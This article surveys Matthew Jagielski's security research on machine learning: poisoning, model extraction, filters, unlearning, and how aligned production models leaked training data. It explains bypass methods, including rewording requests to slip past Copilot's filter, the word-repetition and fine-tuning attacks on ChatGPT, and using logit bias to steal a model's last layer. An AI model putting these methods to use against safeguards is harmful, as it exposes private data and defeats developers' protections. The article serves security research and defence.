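# Matthew Jagielski's attack research and the durability of AI safeguards

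## Who Matthew Jagielski is and how security researchers judge a safeguard

Matthew Jagielski is a computer scientist who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. Since 2018 he and various co-authors have shown how outsiders can corrupt a model's training data, copy a model through its public interface, or extract text from its training data. Much of this work bears on safeguards, which here means measures meant to stop a model from leaking data or helping with harm, or to stop other people from copying it. A safeguard's durability is how well it withstands attempts to defeat or remove it.

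Jagielski earned his doctorate at Northeastern University in Boston under Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru, then became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His homepage still lists him there, but its latest news item dates from December 2023. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, May 2025), on which he is the last author, also lists him at Google DeepMind. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, October 2025) lists him at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and notes that he did the work while at Google DeepMind. No later change of employer seems to be on public record.

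Nearly everything Jagielski has published is joint work, sometimes with a dozen authors, so his opinions are hard to separate from those of his teams. He stated them most directly in *Embracing Memorization*, a talk at a 2024 workshop on privacy-preserving AI. Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce its training data, word for word or closely. He argued that it can be useful and harmless, since a model's knowledge of the world is itself memorization. He suggested asking what a model memorizes, for which application, and in what form. For instance, he would accept a model memorizing his thesis but not his emails, unless perhaps the application runs on his own machine. The last slide ends with "PPML is a safeguard, so stay skeptical!", where PPML stands for privacy-preserving machine learning. The slides do not explain what that scepticism should involve, so one has to look to his papers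 and a blog post he wrote in 2020.

### What the attacker wants

In a model extraction attack, someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs tries to reconstruct it. In their post *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’*, Jagielski and Papernot (2020) argued that nobody can design or judge such an attack before establishing what the attacker wants. A thief who wants to stop paying for the service needs a copy with high accuracy, meaning one that gets the task right. Someone doing reconnaissance wants to use the copy in another attack, perhaps on the privacy of the training data, and so needs high fidelity, meaning that the copy agrees with the original even where the original is wrong.

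They illustrated the difference with a model that draws a line between red crosses and blue dots and puts four of the points on the wrong side. The thief would prefer a copy that corrects the four mistakes, since it is a better product even though it is a less faithful replica. The attacker on reconnaissance would want the mistakes repeated.

The attacker's goal also determines the method. An attacker can send the model a pile of unlabelled data, treat its answers as labels and train a new model on them. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, the paper by Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues behind the post, showed that if the copy also learns from unlabelled data, the attacker needs answers for only a small fraction of the pile. But this kind of training cannot produce an exact copy. To check this, the team ran the same training twice, simulating an attacker who knew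 everything about how the original model was trained. The two runs produced different models because of random starting values, the random order of the data and small irregularities in how graphics chips do arithmetic.

Making an exact copy requires a different kind of attack. In a small network with two layers of ReLUs (units whose output is zero until their input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line), the network's output along any line of inputs consists of straight pieces. Each bend is where one unit switches on or off, and the change of slope there reveals that unit's weights. An earlier team devised this method for exact arithmetic, and Jagielski's team made it work with the rounded numbers that real computers use.

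A claim that a model is "protected against extraction" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of extraction. Jagielski and Papernot thought that restricting access could block faithful copying of some models, but that an attacker with enough queries and accurate answers might be impossible to stop. When presenting the research, Jagielski and colleagues gave two examples of such restrictions: showing only the model's final label instead of its full output, and limiting the rate of queries.

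*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) fairly criticises many extraction studies, including the one by Jagielski's team, for giving the attacker unlabelled data that resemble the victim's training data without measuring how much those data contribute to the attack's efficiency. Without such data, an attacker needs drastically more queries. An evaluation therefore has to specify what data the attacker has, as well as the attacker's goal.

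### Threat models and the worst case

Security researchers write these assumptions down in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend. Carlini and colleagues give an unusually concrete one. Their attacker is a capable cybercrime group, technically skilled but well short of a government agency, that can run the best large language models and is short of money and staff time. It wants profit, and they express the value of an attack as

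value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack.

The formula explains why criminals have tended to leave obscure software alone. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break than one with 10,000,000, but not a thousand times easier. The formula also shows how a fall in the price of an attack can undo a protection that nobody has technically broken. In one experiment, the team searched half a million Enron emails for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 for about $1.50, with just under 70% of its hits correct. A language model found over 600 for roughly $60 to $100, with more than 95% correct. On the team's assumptions, the model was more profitable once a stolen password was worth more than 40 cents. These prices are from May 2025, and the team expected them to fall. If a safeguard works mainly by making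 an attack expensive, researchers have to recheck its durability as the price drops.

A threat model also distinguishes average-case safety, or how often things go wrong with ordinary users and inputs, from worst-case security, or whether anything within an attacker's means goes wrong. An attacker will look for a case that fails and then reuse it, so a model that behaves well 999 times in 1,000 may be a fine product and still be insecure. Attackers, meanwhile, lose little when their own language model is unreliable. Carlini and colleagues observe that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the criminal loses only 10% of the value.

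Even the way researchers combine test results can hide the worst case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) discussed this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* for adversarial examples, which are inputs (usually images) altered slightly to make a classifier err. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the test images, but on different halves. Scored against one attack at a time, the classifier keeps 50% accuracy. But an attacker who can choose the attack for each image always succeeds, so the true accuracy is zero. The researchers recommended scoring each image against whichever attack works best on it. If f(a(x)) is 1 when the classifier survives attack a on image x and 0 when it doesn't, the number to report is the mean over x of the minimum over a, not the minimum over a of the mean over x.

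### Why passing the old tests is weak evidence

The same authors defined an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. (Security papers usually call a safeguard a defence.) They held that a strong defence must withstand future attacks within the threat model as well as existing ones. For years hardly anyone met this standard. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which reviews this history, seven of the nine defences these authors examined relied on obfuscated gradients. An attacker can use a gradient to find which small change to an input will increase the model's error fastest. Obfuscating the gradient makes it unreliable, so attacks that follow it fail, but the inputs that fool the model still exist.

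After that, researchers began to test their defences adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, put the share of defences with such tests at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got around every one. The defence's authors acknowledged that the attack worked in every case but one, where they did not reply.

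One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is an example of this. It keeps only the k largest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can then alter which signals survive, so the output jumps around and the gradient becomes useless to an attack that follows it. Tramèr and colleagues list it among the defences that call for a different way of searching. Some attacks don't need gradients and use only the model's output scores.

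The team found that the original adaptive tests had often missed these weaknesses because people reused an attack tailored to an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the failed ones and needed no new techniques, only a careful reading of the particular defence. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and the team concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate the work of adapting attacks to each one. They wrote that some of the ideas behind the defences might have merit, but that the defences' proponents had yet to show it against a strong attack.

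The pattern has carried over to newer systems. *TriShieldRAG* reports a layered defence for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. The attacker defeated it without a custom attack, needing only to read the specification.

### Poisoning a regression model, and repairing it

Jagielski's first well-known paper, *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), covers both attack and defense. It studies poisoning, where the attacker slips bad records into the training data. The target is linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a house price or a drug dose, by fitting a line (or its equivalent in many dimensions) as closely as possible to the known examples. The usual measure of its error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and true values. The gap for a single record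 is its residual.

In their threat model, the attacker wants to make predictions less accurate overall. In the stronger version, the attacker knows the training data and the learning method. In the weaker version, the attacker must work from a similar dataset. In the main experiments, the attacker controls between 4% and 20% of the training set, and every poisoned value must lie within the normal range.

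The victim fits a line to the whole training set, poison included, and the attacker searches for the poison points that make that line most wrong. The attack starts with copies of real records with the answers flipped. It moves each point in the direction that most increases the error, refits the line, and repeats until the error stops growing. For linear regression, the attacker can calculate exactly how the line will shift as a point moves. Earlier poisoning attacks targeted models that sort things into categories, and they kept each poison point's answer fixed. In regression the answer is a number, so the team could adjust it too. The best version produced errors up to 6.83 times as high as an adapted earlier attack did, and up to 155.7 times as high as a clean model's. The team also built a much faster but usually somewhat weaker attack that needs only rough statistics of the data.

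In a test of one common form of regression on data for the anticoagulant warfarin, poisoning 20% of the training set changed the recommended dose by 139% for half of the patients and by 359% for a tenth of all patients.

Statisticians already had methods for fitting lines to bad data. Huber regression gives distant points less weight, and RANSAC fits random subsets of the data and discards points that don't fit. Both are designed for the average case, where bad points come from noise or stray errors. These attackers deliberately placed their points among the genuine ones, where they did not look like outliers. On the house-price data, the attack multiplied the error of one standard model by about 60. Huber regression made the result 3.28 times worse than no defence. RANSAC helped, but the error was still 4.66 times that of the clean model.

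The team's own defence, TRIM, works as follows. Suppose the training set holds n genuine records plus some poison.

1. Pick n records at random and fit a line to them.
2. Measure how far every record in the full set lies from that line.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest residuals and fit a new line to those.
4. Repeat until the error stops changing.

Poisoned points can survive the selection only if they lie close to the line, where they can do little damage. For the regression models the team tested, TRIM brought the error to within 1% of the clean model's, and on the house-price data it took 0.02 seconds on average.

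They also proved a bound that holds for any choice of poisoned points. Let α be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of genuine ones, with α below 1. Then the best solution to TRIM's selection problem fits at least a share 1 − α of the genuine records with a mean squared error of no more than

(1 + α/(1 − α)) × the training loss of the clean model.

With one poisoned point for every five genuine ones, the factor is 1.25. Security researchers want worst-case statements like this one, but it applies to the best possible solution, and TRIM can stop at one that is good but not the best. The 1% figure therefore rests on experiments, which tested TRIM against an attack designed to hurt an undefended model. By the standard that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner set out that same year, the experiments lacked an adaptive test. An attacker who knew about TRIM might look for points that pass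 its selection and still shift the fitted line.

Other researchers soon examined the defence. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) reports a stronger poisoning attack on regression than the earlier ones, and treats TRIM as the closest existing defence to its own. The more telling result concerns the number n, which the defender has to supply. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports experiments that ran TRIM with a range of guesses about the share of poison. The error rose both when the guess was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM threw out genuine records. TRIM performs very well if the defender knows how much poison there is, but in practice the attacker decides that amount.

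## Output filters, deduplication, distillation and unlearning

Much of Jagielski's later work concerns protecting training data from people who use the model, rather than protecting the model from poisoned data. The simplest such safeguard is an output filter, which checks the model's text before the user sees it and blocks anything copied from the training data. By 2022, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching public code.

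### How MemFree works and what gets past it

GitHub kept the details of its filter secret, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built their own, MemFree. They tested it on models with public training data in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (2022). Jagielski was one of eight authors, and his work included reading the filtered models' output.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each candidate a probability. MemFree intervenes each time the model chooses a token.

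1. The model proposes its next token.
2. The filter takes that token together with the nine before it and looks up the ten-token sequence in an index of the training data.
3. If the sequence is in the index, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model has to pick another.
4. If it isn't, the token stands and the model moves on to the next one.

The output therefore never contains a ten-token sequence from the index. The index is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally reports one that isn't there. For a training set of about 800 gigabytes, an index of repeated sequences took 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for an index of every sequence. In the experiments, the team stored only sequences that occurred at least ten times, since models mostly memorize text that is repeated in their training data.

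A cruder filter would check only the finished output and regenerate it if it matched training data. When the model assigns a memorized passage very high probability, retries would keep producing it and the user would get no output. The filter would also miss text that starts as a copy and then diverges.

MemFree made the output much less similar to the original text, including for the larger models, which memorize more. But when the filter forbids a token, the model takes its next choice, which is often a trivial variation such as "&" for "and", a misspelling or an extra space. The model can then continue the memorized passage until the filter blocks another token. The filter therefore allows a copy in which one token in every ten is altered, though any reader would recognize it.

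Copilot's filter had the same weakness. When the team gave Copilot the beginning of a famous function from the video game Quake, it did not complete the function with the filter on. When they changed the style of the request, for instance by giving the variables French names, Copilot completed the function in the new style. Sometimes Copilot's output passed the filter without a change to the request, because it had different capitalization or small mistakes. Before submitting the paper, the team sent it to researchers at GitHub and at OpenAI, which had built the underlying model. These results apply to Copilot as it was in 2022.

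Counting only exact copies also underestimates how much a model has memorized. When Ippolito and colleagues repeated an earlier measurement and included near-copies, the measured memorization doubled in the worst case. They counted an output as a near-copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between two texts. They chose this threshold by reading examples, and they warn that it could miss some near-copies and wrongly count other outputs.

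### Safeguards that reveal the data they protect

Making the filter stricter creates another problem, because outsiders can learn what is in the training data from what the filter blocks. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, again including Jagielski, studied such leaks, in which the parts built around a model reveal more than the model would on its own.

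A perfect filter that blocks every passage from the training data would allow membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in that data. If the system produces a passage, the passage was not in the data. To show that a passage was in the data, an attacker sets up a context in which any capable model would produce it. If the system still doesn't produce it, the filter has almost certainly blocked it.

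The team tried it on Copilot, using successive changes to a popular open-source program. With its filter on, Copilot would reproduce all the code they tested from after October 2021, so GitHub had probably stopped collecting data around then. That date agrees with the cutoff of other OpenAI models. Some older code also got through, which suggests the filter matched text only loosely.

Learning that date harms nobody, but the team also simulated a worse case. They fitted an open model, GPT-Neo, with a permanent filter and added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter's list. They recovered about 90% of the keys by guessing one token at a time and noting which guesses the filter blocked. The model had never seen the keys, so all the leaked information came from the filter. The attack needed roughly 340,000 queries on average, so a tight limit on queries would make it far less practical.

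Filters on incoming queries can also leak what users have sent. Some systems store all their users' queries and reject any new query that is too similar to an earlier one, in order to catch attackers who spread their work over several accounts. An attacker can find out whether an image has been sent before by submitting it and seeing whether the system rejects it. In a test with 1,000 images that had been sent before and 1,000 that had not, this method identified every one correctly.

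### How deduplication ties records together

Deduplication removes repeated or near-identical items from training data. This reduces memorization, because models are much more likely to memorize text that occurs many times. It also looks safer because it happens before training and users never interact with it, but it makes whether one person's record is kept depend on another person's record.

If a system deletes every copy of a duplicated image, an attacker who can add a few images to the training set can test whether a certain picture is already in it. The attacker adds a copy of the picture with the wrong label. If the original is there, deduplication removes both, and the model never learns the wrong label. Otherwise, the attacker's copy stays in the training set, and the model's answers show traces of it.

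Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The attack detected 98% of the training images while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the other images. Without deduplication, the best attack they compared it with detected 6.3% at the same false-alarm rate.

Many systems keep one item from each group of duplicates, which protects the attacker's copy half the time. With a single copy, detection fell to about 41%. The team got around this with a little geometry. Deduplication software turns each image into a list of numbers, treats it as an arrow of length 1, and measures the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It counts them as duplicates if the similarity reaches some threshold α, here 0.9. The attacker makes several images that each have similarity α to the target but lean away from it in different, perpendicular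 directions. Their similarity to each other is then

α × α = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81,

which is below the threshold. If the target is absent, the software sees no duplicates and keeps them all. If the target is present, it links them into one group, and most of them disappear. With eight such images, detection rose to 90%.

A text version of the attack could reveal one unknown word in a document, such as the diagnosis on a standard medical form, if the attacker knows the rest. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one record can change what training produces, but deduplication can undo that guarantee if the developer applies differential privacy only after removing duplicates.

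The team still advises developers to deduplicate. That seems right, because an attacker must be able to plant data in the training set, while memorized duplicates can leak to anyone who uses the model.

### Completing deleted text

Removing text from training data protects it only if the model cannot produce the text anyway. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models, then gave them the first 25 tokens of each training document and checked whether they produced the next 25 word for word. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages. They deleted all the passages found this way from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages.

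The team then deleted any stretch of text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. This lowered the figure to about 1% but removed 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for exact deletion.

Whenever the researchers searched the original data for the source of a surviving passage, they found near-duplicates that exact deletion had missed. One genealogy website, for example, repeats the same paragraph for every surname and changes only the name. After the strictest deletion, most of what survived was simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model and found that software licences, which also use standard wording, were especially common among the passages that model could complete.

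The 40% is a share of the passages that the first model had already memorized, not of everything a developer might delete. Many of those passages exist in a large number of similar versions, and it is hard to decide what counts as the same text. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a model could reproduce a secret that appeared only in one deleted document.

Someone could also exploit that ambiguity. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for the models to have seen and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, for example by replacing half the tokens with random ones. No version shared a long sequence with the original. After brief extra training on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete one of the originals exactly. A dishonest developer could train a model on benchmark answers this way and still pass the usual check for overlap.

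### What a student model inherits from its teacher

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. If only the teacher is trained on the private records, the student might seem safe to release. An attack on the student can do no better than the best possible attack on the teacher, because all the student's information about those records comes through the teacher's outputs. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) measured how much protection distillation gives.

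In this attack, the attacker trains many teacher and student models of their own, half of them with a particular record in the teacher's data and half without. They measure how confident the students in each group are about that record, then check which group the real student resembles more.

On average, distillation made the attack less successful, but it protected the most exposed records much less. For 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, the attacker's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. For the same share of records in a shopping dataset and a hospital dataset, it fell by less than 5 and 4 points, respectively.

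The title refers to a picture of a red parrot, which illustrates how information about the teacher's training data reaches the student. A teacher trained on the picture becomes slightly more likely to classify other reddish images as birds. If the student's training set includes those images, the student learns this tendency too. Using only predictions on ten other images, the team could tell whether the parrot had been in the teacher's data with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten images showed birds.

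These were small models, and most versions of the attack required 100 imitation models. The version that used only other images required 4,000. Doing the same to a large language model would take far more computation. Still, the experiments show that a student can leak data it never saw. Leakage was worse when the student's training images included near-duplicates of the teacher's, so developers should remove those before training the student, though this is only a partial remedy.

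Language models can pass on their training data more directly. Barbero and colleagues studied alignment data, the specialised examples that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions, reason or behave safely. Developers usually introduce the formatting of a chat only at this stage of training. When the team gave open models the opening part of that formatting and nothing else, the models often produced examples very close to the ones they had trained on. (Jagielski gave feedback and helped with the writing.)

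The team conservatively estimated that string matching, which compares texts character by character, would have missed at least nine-tenths of the data that could be extracted. In one case, the model reproduced a mathematics question with its answer but changed the four wrong options and some of the wording around them. String matching gave a similarity of about 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. The team instead used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. It scored the pair at 0.986. The team set the threshold for this method at 0.95 by judging examples, much as Ippolito's team had done.

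They also trained a fresh model on about 930,000 extracted examples. On most benchmarks it roughly matched a model trained on the original data, but it was clearly worse at following precise instructions. This shows that the extracted data are valuable. It doesn't show that they are all copies, since new examples in the same style might teach a model just as well. The team had also cleaned the data with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5. The method requires control over the chat formatting, so it doesn't directly apply to closed models. The team still argues that anyone who distils a model is probably training partly on that model's original training data.

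*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a more recent study, found that distilled student models memorized about 2.4 times less of one web dataset, and 2.1 times less of a Wikipedia dataset, than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The paper describes its extraction results as different from those of Jagielski's team.

The two sets of findings are mostly compatible. The 2026 study measured how much training text a student can reproduce overall. Jagielski and colleagues tested whether an attacker can tell that a particular record was in the training data, and they too found that the average risk fell. A student could recite far less text than an ordinary model and still reveal the presence of a few unusual records. Developers therefore have good reason to use distillation to reduce recitation of training text, but they cannot rely on it if they have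 promised privacy to every individual in the data.

The two studies do differ on the effect of temperature, a distillation setting that, when raised, spreads the teacher's probabilities more evenly over the possible answers. Higher temperatures reduced memorization in the 2026 study but made membership inference slightly easier in the 2023 experiments. The difference may come from the measures or the models, but a developer shouldn't assume that a temperature that reduces memorization also protects against membership inference.

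### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data or knowledge. Interest in it grew with the European Union's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask companies to delete their personal data. Researchers and policymakers have since proposed using it to deal with copyright and dangerous knowledge. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and a large team that includes Jagielski, lawyers and policy specialists argue that the word now covers two different goals. They published a version at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

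One goal is removal, which means ensuring that certain data have no influence on the model. The surest way is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, which is extremely expensive for a large model. The other goal is suppression, which means stopping the model from producing certain outputs, through further training or a filter. Most unlearning methods for generative models suppress outputs and do not guarantee that the information is gone.

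A company that only suppresses someone's data has not complied with a law that requires removal. A company that removes the data may find that the model still produces something similar, because it generalizes from what remains. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. These included people's own photographs in which Mickey Mouse appears, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Liu's team measured this gap between removal and suppression by deleting text and retraining from scratch, which researchers treat as the gold standard of unlearning.

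Removal is hardest to define when the goal is safety. A developer can delete a document that gives the structure of the smallpox virus, but someone could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from ordinary school chemistry, and deleting all of that would ruin the model for students. Harm also depends on what the user already knows and on what they do with an answer that may be harmless in itself. Bogen's team concludes that suppression is often what people want, and that courts and regulators should ask whether a company made reasonable efforts, without expecting perfect results. But a filter has to keep some record of what it blocks, and Debenedetti's team showed how an attacker can read such a record.

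*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, including Jagielski, 2024) gives another argument against relying on removing knowledge to control what a model can do. Language models can learn from the prompt, so a user can put the missing knowledge back. Suppose a model knows what cats and zebras are, but its developer has perfectly erased the concept of a tiger. If a user explains that there is a big, striped kind of cat, the model can reason about tigers again, because it still knows what "big", "striped" and "cat" mean. To prevent this, the developer would have to erase "big" and "striped" too, and then the model could no longer reason about zebras.

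In symbols, let M be the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning, and X̂ the forbidden material. The claim is that, for a suitable prompt,

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂).

No improvement in unlearning methods would fix this, because it applies even to a model that never trained on the forbidden material. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need to filter the model's inputs and outputs, though they acknowledge that such filters also have limits.

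The paper contains no experiments, and its argument is weaker when the user has to supply more information. A user can explain what a tiger is in one sentence, but restoring a body of specialised laboratory knowledge might take many documents. A user who already had those documents, and knew which ones mattered, would need the model less. Unlearning could therefore still hinder an attacker who doesn't know what is missing. To find out how much, evaluators would have to let attackers supply their own material. According to Bogen's team, many safety evaluations of unlearning rely instead on a multiple-choice test, which doesn't allow this.

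## Alignment tuning and API limits in deployed models

Chatbot developers rely heavily on suppression. After a model has learned to predict text, they give it alignment tuning, further training that makes it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With commercial models, they also control the API, the interface through which customers' programs send inputs and receive outputs. In 2023 and 2024, Jagielski and his co-authors tested how well both safeguards withstand attempts to get around them.

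### Worst-case inputs for aligned models

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* whether a model that normally avoids harmful output still avoids it when an attacker builds the worst possible input. They tested for toxic language because a program can search the output for listed words. This crude search also counted a reply in which the model swore and then said it was joking.

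The first experiments used text and let two existing search algorithms change up to 30 tokens of the input. The better algorithm succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model without alignment tuning. Against Vicuna, a chatbot tuned to avoid toxic output, it succeeded at most 8% of the time.

The algorithms' poor results against Vicuna could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the algorithms were weak. To find out which, the team built test cases with known solutions. They ran huge numbers of short token sequences through GPT-2 and picked out responses that appeared only about once in a million tries, so they knew that at least one input produced each response. The algorithms then had to find such an input. The better one solved 11% of the cases, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because it missed most of the solutions known to exist, its failure to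 break a model is poor evidence that the model is safe.

Models that also accept images were easy to attack. An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts, following the gradient to move the output toward the desired text. Words can't be adjusted this way because text consists of separate tokens. Starting from random noise, the team created images that made every image-and-text model they tested produce the toxic text they had chosen, with a 100% success rate. These were small research models from 2023, and the attack needed full access to their parameters, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

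Such models convert an image into the same kind of numbers they use to represent words. Carlini and colleagues therefore knew that some numerical inputs would defeat the alignment tuning, but not whether any real sequence of words could do the same. They conjectured that a better text attack would find such a sequence.

### Extracting training data from ChatGPT

Weak attacks also made a commercial product look safer than it was. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested whether ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) would reproduce its training data. They first used the usual method of giving a model random snippets of web text and seeing what it writes next. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens ChatGPT produced belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the web, compared with 0.85% for a related model that OpenAI had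 not tuned for conversation.

ChatGPT had two apparent protections against revealing its training data. It answers what the user types instead of continuing the text, and alignment tuning may also have taught it to decline. The team got past both by asking it to repeat a single word endlessly. After a few hundred repetitions, the model often drifted into unrelated text, which the team called divergence. Most of that text was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from the training data.

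The team spent $200 in fees to recover more than 10,000 different passages of ChatGPT's training data, including poems, computer code and the contact details of real people. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters. Memorized personal information appeared in 16.9% of the outputs the team checked for it. The team suspects that a long run of one token affects the model internally like the marker that separates documents during training, so the model acts as if it were starting a new document. They found signs of this in an open model but couldn't look inside ChatGPT.

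OpenAI has not released ChatGPT's training data, so the team needed another way to verify the matches. They combined four public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte dataset and indexed it for fast exact-string searches. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched. To choose that length, they had compared the collections with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe. The method misses a lot of memorized text. When the team searched for 494 outputs by hand on Google, they found 150 of them online, compared with 70 in their dataset.

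The tuning also hid memorization from a standard test. The team gave ChatGPT the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens. It did so for 3.5% of them, although it had already recited them all, while the sibling model did so for 75%. An auditor who ran this test on ChatGPT alone would have concluded that it had memorized very little.

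### Blocking an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), a blog post about the attack, distinguishes a vulnerability (a flaw in a system) from an exploit (a way of using the flaw to do harm). A developer can easily block the word-repetition exploit by training the model to refuse such requests or by filtering them out. But the model would still have memorized its training data and be prone to divergence, and another exploit might look nothing like the first. An output filter such as MemFree would also leave the memorized text inside the model.

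The team therefore urged companies to test the base model (the model before alignment tuning) as well as the tuned model and the complete product. They acknowledged the objection that testing the base model might reveal little about the product, since a model trained on the whole internet can produce hate speech and tuning is meant to prevent that. The objection is weaker for memorization, because tuning left the memorized data in the model and a cheap attack extracted it.

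The version presented at ICLR two years later, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), supports the distinction. It reports that the original attack extracted 27,171 passages for the same $200, and it adds a second exploit. OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers train its models further on their own examples. The team used it to teach the models to continue text again instead of answering it, for $3 with GPT-3.5 and $30 with GPT-4. Afterwards, about 24% of GPT-3.5's responses and 20% of GPT-4's contained memorized text that wasn't in the fine-tuning examples. The word-repetition attack had not worked on GPT-4.

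Fine-tuning also let the attacker choose a target. When given the beginning of a passage that GPT-3.5 was known to have memorized, the fine-tuned model reproduced the next 50 tokens verbatim more than 75% of the time. It did so about 4% of the time for excerpts from published books, which may not have been in the training data. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also diverged, in 44% of trials, but it rarely recited anything, and the team traced what it did recite to only 23 documents.

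The experiments date from late 2023 and early 2024, so the results describe the models of that time. By 2025, OpenAI had blocked the original attack, but the team thought the fine-tuning attack would be hard to stop without large changes to the service.

### Recovering part of a model through its API

An API can also leak information about the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and twelve colleagues, including Jagielski, recovered the exact width of several OpenAI models and, for two of them, the entire last layer.

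A language model first turns a prompt into a list of internal numbers. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, h. The last layer turns the list into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The attack is possible because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the list has numbers. LLaMA 7B, an open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

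Take an invented model with four tokens and only two internal numbers, x and y. Suppose its last layer calculates the scores as A = x, B = y, C = x + y and D = 2x − y. As a matrix, W, this layer has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts happen to produce the internal numbers (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). The attacker can't see W or the internal numbers, only these scores:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
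|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third column is twice the first plus the second. However many prompts the attacker adds, each new column will be some mixture of the first two, because only two numbers inside the model can vary. The number of columns needed to build all the others is the rank of the matrix, and here it is 2, the hidden dimension. In general, if Q is the table of scores and H holds the internal numbers for each prompt, then

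Q = W × H, so rank(Q) ≤ h,

and with enough varied prompts the two are equal. Real scores contain rounding errors, so the attacker looks for the point where the remaining variation suddenly drops to almost nothing.

The same table reveals the last layer, W, multiplied by a matrix the attacker doesn't know. The table's first two columns form a matrix with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5), which equals W × G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix with the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Queries cannot identify the original W, because a model with W × G as its last layer, and earlier layers adjusted to compensate, would give exactly the same outputs.

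Commercial APIs didn't show all the scores. OpenAI's gave log-probabilities, which are scores shifted by an unknown amount, for only the five most likely tokens. But its logit bias feature let customers raise the score of any token. The team used it to push a few tokens at a time into the top five, then subtracted the increase. The unknown shift is the same for all five tokens in a response, so it cancels out when the attacker subtracts one token's log-probability from another's.

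Finding the hidden dimension of OpenAI's ada model (1,024) cost $1, and finding babbage's (2,048) cost $2. Recovering their last layers cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5, finding the dimension cost $200 and $800, and the team estimated that recovering the last layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it. OpenAI confirmed that the GPT-3.5 dimensions were correct, and the team didn't publish them at OpenAI's request.

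The attack recovered none of the earlier layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to those layers. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds about 131 million of the model's 7 billion parameters, or less than 2%. The team saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and left open whether attacks like theirs were more dangerous than ordinary distillation.

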